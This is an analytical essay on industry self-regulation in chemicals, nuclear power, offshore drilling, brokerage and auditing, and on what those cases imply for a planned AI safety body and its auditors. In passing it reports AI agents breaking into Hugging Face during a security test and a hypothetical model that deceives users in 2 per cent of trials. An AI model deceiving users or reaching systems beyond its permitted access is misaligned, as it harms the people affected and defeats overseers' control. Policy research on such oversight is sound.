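The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a spotless record therefore suffered for what Union Carbide had done.

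Canadian chemical makers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, brought it to the United States, where its members ratified it in October 1989. They wanted to regain the public's trust and expected stricter laws if they did nothing. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

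Every member of the American association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the plant's neighbours, pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products after sale.

The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without giving an amount. A plant that cut its annual releases of a solvent from 100,000 pounds to 99,000 was reducing them, and so was a plant that halved them. King and Lenox point out that a company could even meet the requirement with a programme to use less office paper.

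### Why nobody was expelled

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association told companies they could "move at the pace that's right for them" as long as they reported some progress. In 1996 it added a voluntary peer review, which checked whether a company had systems for meeting its goals but did not measure its emissions or look for violations of the law.

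The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes. It had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, although it had begun to contact slow members and offer help. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can jointly punish another company in their industry. A lobby also has more influence when it represents more of its industry, so the association had a reason to keep even its worst members.

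The only remaining pressure was embarrassment at regular meetings of chief executives, where those from leading companies pressed the laggards to catch up. INPO puts similar pressure on the heads of nuclear utilities, but it relies on ratings by its own inspectors, whereas a chemical executive whose company was doing badly brought a report written by his own staff.

### Did members cut their pollution faster?

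After Bhopal, Congress required manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical their plants released. The government publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers could test the programme without the association's cooperation.

King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

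King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that the government treats as an emergency, giving more weight to those with lower thresholds. Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because the inventory includes both food colouring and phosgene, a gas that armies have used as a weapon. The emergency threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

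They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year. If paint factories with 200 workers typically release 1,000 weighted pounds, one that releases 1,500 is dirtier than expected and one that releases 800 is cleaner. King and Lenox averaged these differences across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked the average from year to year.

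Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began. In one statistical model they also improved more slowly. A second model allowed for lasting differences between companies that the data did not capture, and in that model the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But its estimate of the programme's effect relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that members had not improved faster than non-members.

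The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully announce large cuts in pollution. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme might not have contributed to those cuts.

Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, though the published inventory and a stricter Clean Air Act were also putting pressure on polluters at the time. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

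### Correcting for who joins

Companies choose whether to join the association, so any comparison with non-members can mislead. If companies with old and dirty plants join because they most need good publicity, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. The programme will look more effective than it is if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway.

The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow must now do some of what Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. By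 comparing plants whose owners had stronger and weaker reasons of this kind, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could estimate the effect of membership itself.

The two economists' instruments also included whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, since it had presumably joined for other reasons. The method assumes that cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. That assumption is debatable because engineers in the same company share solutions, though the economists ran statistical checks on their instruments.

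In an early version of the study, membership did not reduce pollution per worker on average, and in several calculations it raised toxic air pollution per worker by 7 to 9 per cent. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect depends on the method and the sample, but neither version found any sign that members cut their pollution faster on average, which matches King and Lenox's finding.

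### Fewer accidents at the same plants

In 2013 the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also published a study of accidents, with results much more favourable to the programme. Their slides presenting it, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe a sample of 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted 304 work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three or more in hospital.

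Members again looked worse at first sight, with 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants. To correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, the economists used another reason for joining that should not affect safety. The Clean Air Act requires plants to install equipment to control certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that mostly emits these pollutants has to cut them with or without Responsible Care, so it may as well join for the publicity. The equipment absorbs or burns fumes before they leave the plant and does little to prevent falls or burst tanks.

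After this correction, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 per cent fall. The estimated fall was 86 per cent for accidents involving chemical processes or the safety practices in the codes. They found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents for every 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The corresponding estimate for process and code-related accidents is 6.70, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, weaker than the usual standard. When the economists matched each member plant with similar plants outside the programme, they found that membership prevented 0.66 accidents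 for every 100 plants, less than a quarter of the larger estimate.

Even on the smaller estimate, the same companies under the same codes seem to have become safer but not cleaner. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and financial benefits of each improvement. An accident can halt production, bring lawsuits and raise insurance premiums. A chief executive who must sign an annual safety report may start asking plant managers about near misses, which costs the company little, and workers also want to avoid accidents.

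Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment. The law did not limit several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them. If this explanation is right, a programme without penalties can get companies to do things that are in their interest but that busy managers neglect. It will achieve much less where safety costs companies money and mainly benefits other people.

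The accident study also provides little evidence about the danger that prompted Responsible Care. It counted accidents to people at work, but most of the victims at Bhopal lived near the plant.

### Outside auditors made little measurable difference

By 2002, government regulations required most of what was in the original codes, and the programme no longer did much to distinguish its members. The association announced a new system based on standard management procedures and compulsory certification by outside auditors.

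King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for playing a direct role in improving the programme. When Lenox repeated his criticisms in 2002, an association official replied that the group had already replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

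Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the member must renew its certificate every three years.

Third-party certification dealt directly with the lack of outside checks, so it should have helped if that had been the main problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on their emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of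 accidents.

Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The first study's result more likely reflects what the auditors were checking. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them. The association had still not set limits on pollution, so a plant with a modest goal and excellent records could pass while releasing as much pollution as before.

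The American Chemistry Council says that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. The comparison does not show how much the programme contributed, because large companies with full-time safety departments are more likely to be members and the figures come from the members' own reports.

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted

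On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig above it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea before engineers sealed the well.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, led by Bob Graham, a former senator, and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. In its January 2011 report, the commission traced the blowout to mistakes by three companies. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies all over the world, so the commissioners doubted that such failures were limited to BP.

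The commissioners also blamed the government. The Minerals Management Service, which inspected offshore rigs, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars in royalties from them. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. They wanted a new, independent agency to oversee safety, with better-trained staff and more money.

But the commissioners did not think even a much better agency would be enough, because drilling technology was changing quickly and the companies understood it better than any inspector. An inspector who visits a rig once a month can test a valve, but he will probably not be there when the crew has to interpret a strange pressure reading. The commissioners therefore recommended that the industry create a safety institute like INPO to supplement the government's work, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported. Reilly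 had said earlier that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

The nuclear industry encouraged the idea. INPO officials appeared before the commission, and Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, said a strong body like INPO would have spread lessons about well pressure "long before" the accident. That may be optimistic, given that INPO's own reviewers missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. But the oil industry did have lessons to share. Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew had narrowly escaped a similar one in the North Sea, and the Deepwater Horizon crew never received the company's account of it.

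The commissioners titled their chapter on the industry *Safety is not proprietary*, meaning that companies may keep the location of oil secret but should share what they know about preventing crew deaths.

### The trouble with the American Petroleum Institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API) already set safety standards for the industry. It had published them since 1924 and had about 500, on everything from pipes to well cement. The government had copied many of them into its own regulations. The API was also the industry's main lobby in Washington.

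The commissioners thought these two jobs conflicted. In a passage that ThinkProgress quoted, they called the API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" and said the new body must operate apart from it.

The first objection was to how the API wrote standards. It worked by consensus among its members, so a company with older equipment could hold out for a requirement that it already met. Because the government relied on these standards, a weak one could also weaken regulation.

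The second was to the API's lobbying. The commission found that the API had opposed changes to an accident-reporting rule that would have helped identify safety risks. *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, published by Oil Change International, which campaigns against the industry, quotes this finding.

Suppose an API safety team discovers that a common type of valve often fails in deep water. A safety body would want every company and the government to know at once. But a lobby fighting a costly new rule on valves has a reason to keep the finding quiet, because it is the best evidence for the rule. The team's report may be delayed until after the vote, even if everyone on the team is honest. The nuclear industry avoids this problem by using INPO for inspections and a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, for lobbying.

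The API rejected the commission's view of the industry. Its official Erik Milito said that "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of a single incident did a great disservice to the people who worked in it. He also said that companies had already taken significant action on safety, Van Ryan (2011) reported for the API in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*. Safety+Health noted that the API was by then developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling.

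Using the API had practical advantages, because it had the committees, the engineers and the companies' trust, and a new organisation would have had to recruit many of the same people. But the safety body could have drawn on the API's expertise without answering to the same board as the lobbyists.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, the API announced the Center for Offshore Safety. It made the Center part of the API, alongside its standards and certification work and apart from its lobbying staff. The Center has its own governing board, drawn from the industry, and is based in Houston rather than Washington.

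Membership is voluntary, and a company can join without belonging to the API. Members include large producers such as BP, Chevron and Shell, as well as companies that own rigs or supply equipment and services. The Center began with deepwater drilling.

Much of the Center's work concerns safety management systems, the written procedures by which a company identifies dangers, trains its crews and investigates accidents. The API had long recommended these systems, but in 2009 it opposed a federal proposal to make them compulsory. After the disaster, the government required every offshore operator to have one and based the requirement on the API's recommended practice. The Center helps companies follow that practice and certifies members that pass an audit.

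In 2013 the government's new offshore safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, tightened the rule. Independent auditors accredited by an organisation the Bureau approves must now lead the required audits. The Bureau approved the Center as an accreditor. A part of the oil industry's trade association therefore decides who is qualified to check whether oil companies comply with a federal safety rule, and the companies choose and pay the auditors. SAFA would have a similar say over the auditors of AI developers. Offshore, however, the Bureau can still read the audits, inspect the rigs itself and fine the operators.

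Members also send the Center data on deaths, injuries, spills, losses of well control and failures of important equipment, along with lessons from incidents. The Center publishes combined figures every year without naming companies. Engineers can learn from a crane accident at another company, but a journalist cannot use the report to find out which company has the most crane accidents. Unlike INPO, the Center does not send its own teams to rate every member.

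Independent reviewers have welcomed some of this work but have repeatedly questioned the Center's position inside the API. In 2016 a National Academies committee on offshore safety culture called for a safety organisation independent of the API, as the commission had five years earlier. A 2023 National Academies report found that offshore safety had improved since 2010, though unevenly across companies. It is hard to say how much the Center contributed, because the government rewrote its rules and replaced its regulator in the same period. Nobody appears to have compared members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, and the combined figures would not allow it.

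### What nuclear power had and drilling lacked

A more independent centre would still have had a harder job than INPO. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares the two industries' efforts on safety but notes significant differences between them. Several of these weakened the incentives that made INPO work:

- Nuclear operators share the bill for a severe accident under the Price-Anderson Act. BP and its partners in the well had to pay for the spill, and Shell and Chevron owed nothing towards it.
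- Most electric utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company could help its neighbour without losing customers. Regulators also usually let it recover the cost of safety work through its prices. Oil companies bid against one another for places to drill, and they cannot raise the world price of oil to pay for a safer well.
- BP largely insured itself, so no insurer could press it to improve as the nuclear utilities' joint insurer can.
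- A utility runs its own plant with mostly its own staff. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP made the main decisions about the well, but most of the crew worked for Transocean and other contractors. A review of any one company could have missed a misunderstanding between two of them.
- A reactor stays where it is for decades, under the same regulator. A drilling rig can finish a well in the Gulf and go to work off Brazil or West Africa.
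- The Minerals Management Service had the power to stop unsafe drilling, but it had far fewer people than the NRC to find out when it should.

Oil companies, like the nuclear utilities, could lose business because of another company's accident. After the blowout, the government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf, and companies with good safety records and no connection to BP lost months of work. But the government lifted the ban that October, and drivers kept buying petrol throughout. The utilities had more to fear, because after Three Mile Island the public could decide to do without new reactors.

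## When self-regulation has delivered accountability

No single feature separates the bodies that have held companies to account from those that have not. The table compares them by who writes the rules, who pays, what happens to violators, what the public can see and what the government can do.

| Regime | Who writes the rules | Who pays | What happens to a violator | What the public can see | What the government can do |
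|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (nuclear power) | INPO and its members | Mostly members, through dues | Pressure from other chief executives; dearer insurance | Very little; ratings are private | Fine or close the plant, through the NRC |
| FINRA (brokers) | FINRA, with SEC approval | Members, who must belong | Fine, suspension or ban | Rules and most penalties | Rewrite rules, cancel penalties, revoke registration |
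| Airlines' reporting programmes | Airline, FAA and usually a union | Airline | Extra training for an honest mistake | Very little | Investigate reckless violations separately |
| Boeing's certification unit | FAA | Boeing | Refused approval; fines for the company | Little of the underlying work | Take back the tasks; ground the aircraft |
| Grid standards before 2005 | Power companies | Power companies | Usually only peer pressure | Standards, but little about who broke them | Propose voluntary standards |
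| Grid standards now | Power companies draft and vote; FERC approves | Electricity users, through a charge | Fine | Standards and many of the fines | Reject a standard, order a new one, impose fines |
| Auditors' peer review, to 2002 | Accounting profession | Accounting firms | Request to improve; rarely expulsion | Reviewers' general reports | Sue a firm, but not run the reviews |
| PCAOB (auditors) | PCAOB, with SEC approval | Mostly public companies, through a compulsory fee | Fine or loss of registration | Findings on sampled audits, without clients' names | Appoint and remove the board, control its budget |
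| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Trade association | Members | Offers of help; peer pressure | Each plant's toxic releases, under federal law | Enforce general law |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Trade association, alongside federal rules | Members | Loss of a certificate | Combined figures, without companies' names | Inspect rigs and fine operators |

INPO is a demanding inspector even though the industry funds it and it writes its own standards. The auditors' peer reviews had the same two features, but Arthur Andersen received a favourable report. Strong legal powers don't guarantee strict enforcement either, since the SEC had them while Allen Stanford was defrauding FINRA members' customers. It seems to matter more whether companies have their own reason to want strict enforcement and, if they don't, whether someone else can impose it.

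### Why members prefer a lenient body

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why an industry left alone will police itself too little. It models a body that investigates its members for fraud and aims to make those members as well off as possible.

In the model, a customer gives a broker money to invest. Only the broker sees how the investment turns out, so the broker can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. The brokers' self-regulatory body can pay to investigate whether a report is true, and it decides in advance what share of the reports of bad results to investigate.

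A broker may stay honest because he fears an investigation, or because the customer pays him a success fee for reporting a good result. The fee has to be larger when investigations are rarer.

In a hypothetical case, an investment earns $180, and a broker who hides this and gets caught loses all of it. If the body investigates a third of reports of poor returns, a lying broker keeps the $180 two times in three, or $120 on average, so the customer must offer him about $120 to tell the truth. If the body investigates two-thirds of these reports, lying brings in $60 on average, and a fee of about $60 is enough.

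The lenient policy moves $60 from the customer to the broker, even though the broker is honest in both cases. Brokers still compete for customers, but leniency gives them some of the power of a monopoly. None of them can undercut the others by much, because the cost of keeping a broker honest depends on how often their self-regulatory body investigates.

The body would still investigate, but at a lower rate than customers would choose. Customers with other uses for their money go elsewhere as fees rise, so the body chooses the rate of investigation that earns its members the most.

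Now suppose the government sees the body's rate and can then add investigations of its own. These cost more because the government knows less about the business, and customers bear the cost. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns payoffs to this contest for a laboratory experiment. The payoffs below come from that paper. They are illustrative, and the members' points are on a different scale from the customers' points.

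| Share the body investigates | Payoffs with no government (members, customers) | Share a government would add | Payoffs with a government (members, customers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 1 | 67% | 8, 6 |
| 32% | 17, 7 | 32% | 10, 9 |
| 67% | 11, 13 | 0% | 11, 13 |

With no government, the body investigates 32 per cent of bad reports, because that rate gives its members their best result, 17 points. Customers get 7. With a government watching, the same rate would earn members only 10 points, because the government would add costly investigations of its own. The body therefore does better to investigate 67 per cent, which gives members 11 points and customers 13, and leaves the government no reason to investigate anyone.

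In the model, government oversight doubles the self-regulatory body's effort without any government investigations taking place, so an observer who counted investigations might conclude that the oversight was useless. Van Koten and Ortmann found that people playing the roles of the body and the government behaved as the model predicts. The experiment assumed how brokers and customers would react, so it tested only part of the theory.

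In two of Van Koten and Ortmann's eight numerical examples, however, the self-regulatory body does best to investigate at the lower rate and leave the remaining investigations to the government.

### The government has to be able to act

The threat in the model works because the government can see what the body is doing, investigate and punish. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 points to 55 in one variation, the rate at which the body had to investigate to keep the government from stepping in fell from 67 per cent to 54. A private body needs to do only as much as the government would otherwise have done, so it will tend to be lenient where the agency finds investigation difficult.

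The clearest real case is the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect, and the managers lost their jobs only after the NRC had shut the reactors. Legal power also achieves little if an agency doesn't use it. The SEC left its powers unused for years over Stanford's Ponzi scheme, and FERC did the same after the 2011 freeze.

Individual companies also promise to police themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for those that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that committed to self-policing followed through.

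Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. But it found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records.

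The finding about threats seems to contradict the model, in which a threat makes the body work. One explanation is that the two kinds of threat differ. A company that promises to audit itself to escape a fine this month has what it wanted once the fine goes away, whereas a standing chance of inspection gives it a reason to keep auditing next year. Ruvinsky's summary of the research in *Virtue or Else* likewise gives more weight to the regulator's attention than to its threats.

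The American government can currently punish an AI developer more easily than it can inspect one, which is the wrong balance. It showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw models, but its testing centre is small. The leading companies also made their recent promises under political pressure. If the Clean Air Act results carry over, someone will need to keep checking whether the companies follow through.

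### One company's accident has to hurt the others

In the economists' model, a dishonest broker harms only his own customer, so the other brokers have no reason to care. But in nuclear power, a meltdown in Ohio could close reactors in Illinois. INPO's members pay for intrusive inspections partly to protect themselves from the consequences of accidents at one another's plants.

Shared danger explains why an industry sets up a safety programme better than it explains whether the programme works. Nash, who studies trade associations, observed that they have imposed environmental codes on members only in industries the public considers untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry was one of these after Bhopal. Other chemical companies suffered for Union Carbide's disaster, but members of Responsible Care, the industry's safety programme, did not cut their pollution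 faster than companies outside it.

Some companies will support a programme even though they could leave the expensive work to others. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* followed chemical companies for ten years and found evidence that they took part to preserve a generally useful institution, rather than for benefits that only participants received. That helps explain how a programme can last for decades despite free riders, although a programme can last without being strict.

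Frontier AI partly meets this condition. There are only a few leading developers, as there were only a few dozen nuclear utilities, and the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models soon changed how OpenAI launched its own. A serious accident at one developer would probably bring new rules for all of them.

But these companies also compete fiercely. A utility in Illinois could not win customers from one in Ohio, whereas a business that loses confidence in one AI model can move much of its work to another company's. A scandal at one developer may therefore bring its rivals more revenue as well as more regulation. And a developer that delays a release by a month for more testing gives its rivals an extra month to get ahead. In this respect AI is closer to offshore drilling, where companies shared some of the damage from the Deepwater Horizon disaster but kept bidding against each other.

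### Being left out has to cost something

A broker whom FINRA expels cannot sell shares to the public, so brokers have a strong reason to obey its rules. Trade associations usually have no comparable penalty, which affects who joins and how members behave.

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They found that without explicit penalties such as expulsion, these programmes tended to attract the industry's worse performers. The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance, where people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy if the insurer charges everyone the same price and doesn't ask about their health.

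A safety programme can have the same problem. Suppose two chemical companies are considering one that never inspects or expels anyone. The first is clean and already has a good reputation, so it would gain little by joining. The second has leaking tanks and angry neighbours. It would gain more, because it could tell the neighbours that it follows the industry's code without having to repair the tanks. King and Lenox had found this pattern in Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began.

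The number of members a self-regulatory body expels is a poor measure of its strength. INPO said in 2007 that it had never suspended a member, and Responsible Care expelled no one in its first decade. But a suspended utility would have trouble insuring its reactors, while an expelled chemical company would lose little more than the right to use a logo and attend meetings.

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan, would have few ways to penalize developers. A developer that stayed out could go on selling its models, and one that joined with weak safety practices might gain some respectability from membership. Inspecting developers before admitting them would help with weak practices. Giving developers a reason to join is harder, especially if members must delay their releases while outsiders don't.

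A self-regulatory body would also have less power over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. FINRA can cut off a stockbroker's access to the market, which the broker needs every day. Expelling a developer does not remove the copies of a published model that people already have on their own computers. A foreign developer may not care about membership unless American law or customers require it.

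### The inspector needs some independence

Accounting firms cannot withhold pay from the PCAOB's inspectors, who find faults at firms that had always passed their peer reviews. The employees who certified Boeing's designs for the FAA were in a much weaker position because their managers controlled their salaries.

INPO seems to break this rule, because utilities pay for it and lend it many of its evaluators. But these evaluators do not work for the plants they inspect, and an accident at one could threaten their own jobs. Deloitte's reviewers did not work for Andersen either, but Deloitte had little to lose from a bad Andersen audit. So competitors can probably inspect one another well when each would suffer from problems the other has missed.

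Independent funding does not guarantee that an overseer's staff will be loyal to it. The PCAOB employees who leaked inspection plans to KPMG were paid from a compulsory fee.

AI evaluators depend on the companies for money and access. Under the White House Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A testing organisation that wants access to a company's next model has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A researcher with the specialised skills to test a frontier model well could probably earn far more by joining the company that built it.

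### Someone has to be able to measure safety

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could rank its projects because it had records of past crashes and a common way of scoring them. Its members might disagree about costs, but they could see that many people died when pilots flew into high ground and that a warning device prevented such crashes.

Good measurements can miss the main danger. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had good results in other areas while acid was eating through its reactor lid. In the chemical industry, each plant's pollution was on public record, but Responsible Care did not require members to reduce it by any set amount.

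The measurements for AI are much weaker than those in any of these industries. A July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article on the design of an AI regulator argues that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, and the benchmark can then no longer distinguish them. Test results often come without an estimate of their uncertainty. A certificate describes a model on the day of the test, but the developer may change the model the following week.

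If testers ask a model 100 times for help with a dangerous experiment and it refuses every time, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it would help with fewer than about 3 in 100 such requests. If the public made a million similar requests, a failure rate just below that limit would produce nearly 30,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also assumes that testers ask in the same ways as a determined criminal, who might be much more inventive.

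There is also no agreement on what a developer must do about a bad result. A nuclear inspector who finds a failed pump can look up how long the reactor may run without it, but an AI evaluator who finds that a model deceives its users in 2 per cent of trials has no comparable rule. The council's specialists note that no wider system exists for turning such findings into changes in how companies deploy their models.

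The speed of AI development makes all this worse. NERC took fourteen years after the 2011 freeze to get a winter standard it could properly enforce, but Texas still faced the same kind of weather. An AI standard that took even two years to write could describe models no longer in use.

### Outsiders have to see enough to judge

Two professors were able to expose the missing prices on Nasdaq because researchers had access to dealers' quotes. In Ruvinsky's article, Jodi Short makes a similar case for environmental activists, saying they provide "another set of eyeballs" when inspectors can't be everywhere.

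INPO has done well in spite of its secrecy, but the NRC reads its reports and publishes a good deal about the same plants.

A private body can even make outsiders less careful. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), a follow-up to their model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty let customers punish a broker for poor results by damaging his reputation. This is crude, because an honest broker may have been unlucky. But when the brokers set up a body to investigate fraud, its work could displace these penalties and leave customers worse off. A hospital might make the same mistake if it dropped its own tests of an AI model because a standards body had approved it.

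Outside researchers do find faults in AI models that are on sale, but they can't see how a model behaves inside the company before release. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so a check of the finished product would have come too late.

Disclosure is also riskier in AI than in brokerage. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. If a standards body discovered a way to make a model design a weapon, publishing the method could help someone use it. The body's early access to every leading developer's models would also make it a prime target for spies. But if it classified most of its work, the public could not tell whether it was doing the work well. The body could partly address this by publishing which tests a model took and whether it passed, while keeping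 the dangerous details secret.

### What researchers recommend for AI

Three groups of researchers have drawn on other industries to advise on AI, and they differ in how much they trust AI companies. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are the most favourable to voluntary action. In their Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they examine aviation and nuclear power and argue that industry groups were key to making both safer. They think similar groups could use AI companies' expertise and money to reduce risks without burdening the companies excessively.

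The Oxford researchers draw four lessons from each industry. They address five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators, so they expect industry groups to play a large part. Their cases only partly support this, because aviation had the FAA and nuclear power had the NRC, and neither industry can show how well voluntary groups would do without such an agency.

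Mitch, Malone and colleagues are less hopeful in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. They compared seven American regimes that make companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study mainly covers protecting models against theft, misuse and tampering, which is narrower than AI safety as a whole.

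They found that a regime needs a capable organisation to lead it, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance and a means of enforcement. When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied. They then rated four possible arrangements for AI:

- **Standards enforced by government.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. Mitch and colleagues rate this high for both security and compliance, but it would place the heaviest burden on companies.
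- **Approval for federal use.** Only developers that met the standards could sell to federal agencies. This scores medium on both counts, because a company could give up government business and ignore the rules.
- **Certification by industry.** An industry consortium would certify developers after an outside audit, list them publicly and withdraw the certificate from those that failed. It scores medium-low, because companies would have little reason to join and the consortium might weaken its standards to attract them.
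- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own practices while the government shared intelligence and offered services such as trial attacks on their systems. This scores low for both security and compliance.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried most of the arrangements on AI developers. SAFA most resembles certification by industry, though its founders have not yet said whether they would publish a list of certified companies or remove anyone from it. Mitch and colleagues say the best option depends mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to become, and that the possibility of catastrophe may justify government control.

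The Council on Foreign Relations specialists, two of whom used to advise government agencies on AI, accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but they want to split its work into three functions. One organisation, with no funding from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be separate from both.

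The main disagreement is over how involved companies should be in setting the standards. The Oxford researchers see companies' expertise and resources as a reason to involve them. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry-led scheme to be more lenient, though they accept that companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them. The council's specialists would bar industry money from rule-making altogether, which would exclude a body like INPO.

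INPO shows that some industries don't need a rule as strict as theirs. But the rule suits AI fairly well, because AI developers compete as the accounting firms did and would lose less from a rival's failure than nuclear utilities would. The developers' engineers could still comment on drafts. The money would have to come from elsewhere, such as taxpayers or a charge on large business customers, much as public companies rather than accounting firms pay for most of the PCAOB. Only Congress could make such a charge compulsory.

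Good design could fix several other weaknesses without a new law. The founders of a self-regulatory body could pay for its first five years in advance, so that none of them could threaten to withhold dues after a bad report. The body, rather than the company, could assign the auditor. Contracts could guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models and the right to publish their conclusions, and require a new test whenever a developer substantially changed a model. An independent clearing house for incident reports, modelled on NASA's, would let companies learn from one another's mistakes.

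Making it costly for companies to stay out requires government action, though not necessarily by Congress. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the White House budget office could use its purchasing guidance to set the terms for federal use. That would matter to a company that wants Pentagon contracts but would have hardly any effect on a Chinese developer that gives its models away. The shortage of public testers is mostly a problem of funding and salaries, which Congress could fix. A charter can't provide a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe, because developing one will take more research.

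## The argument that companies are writing their own terms

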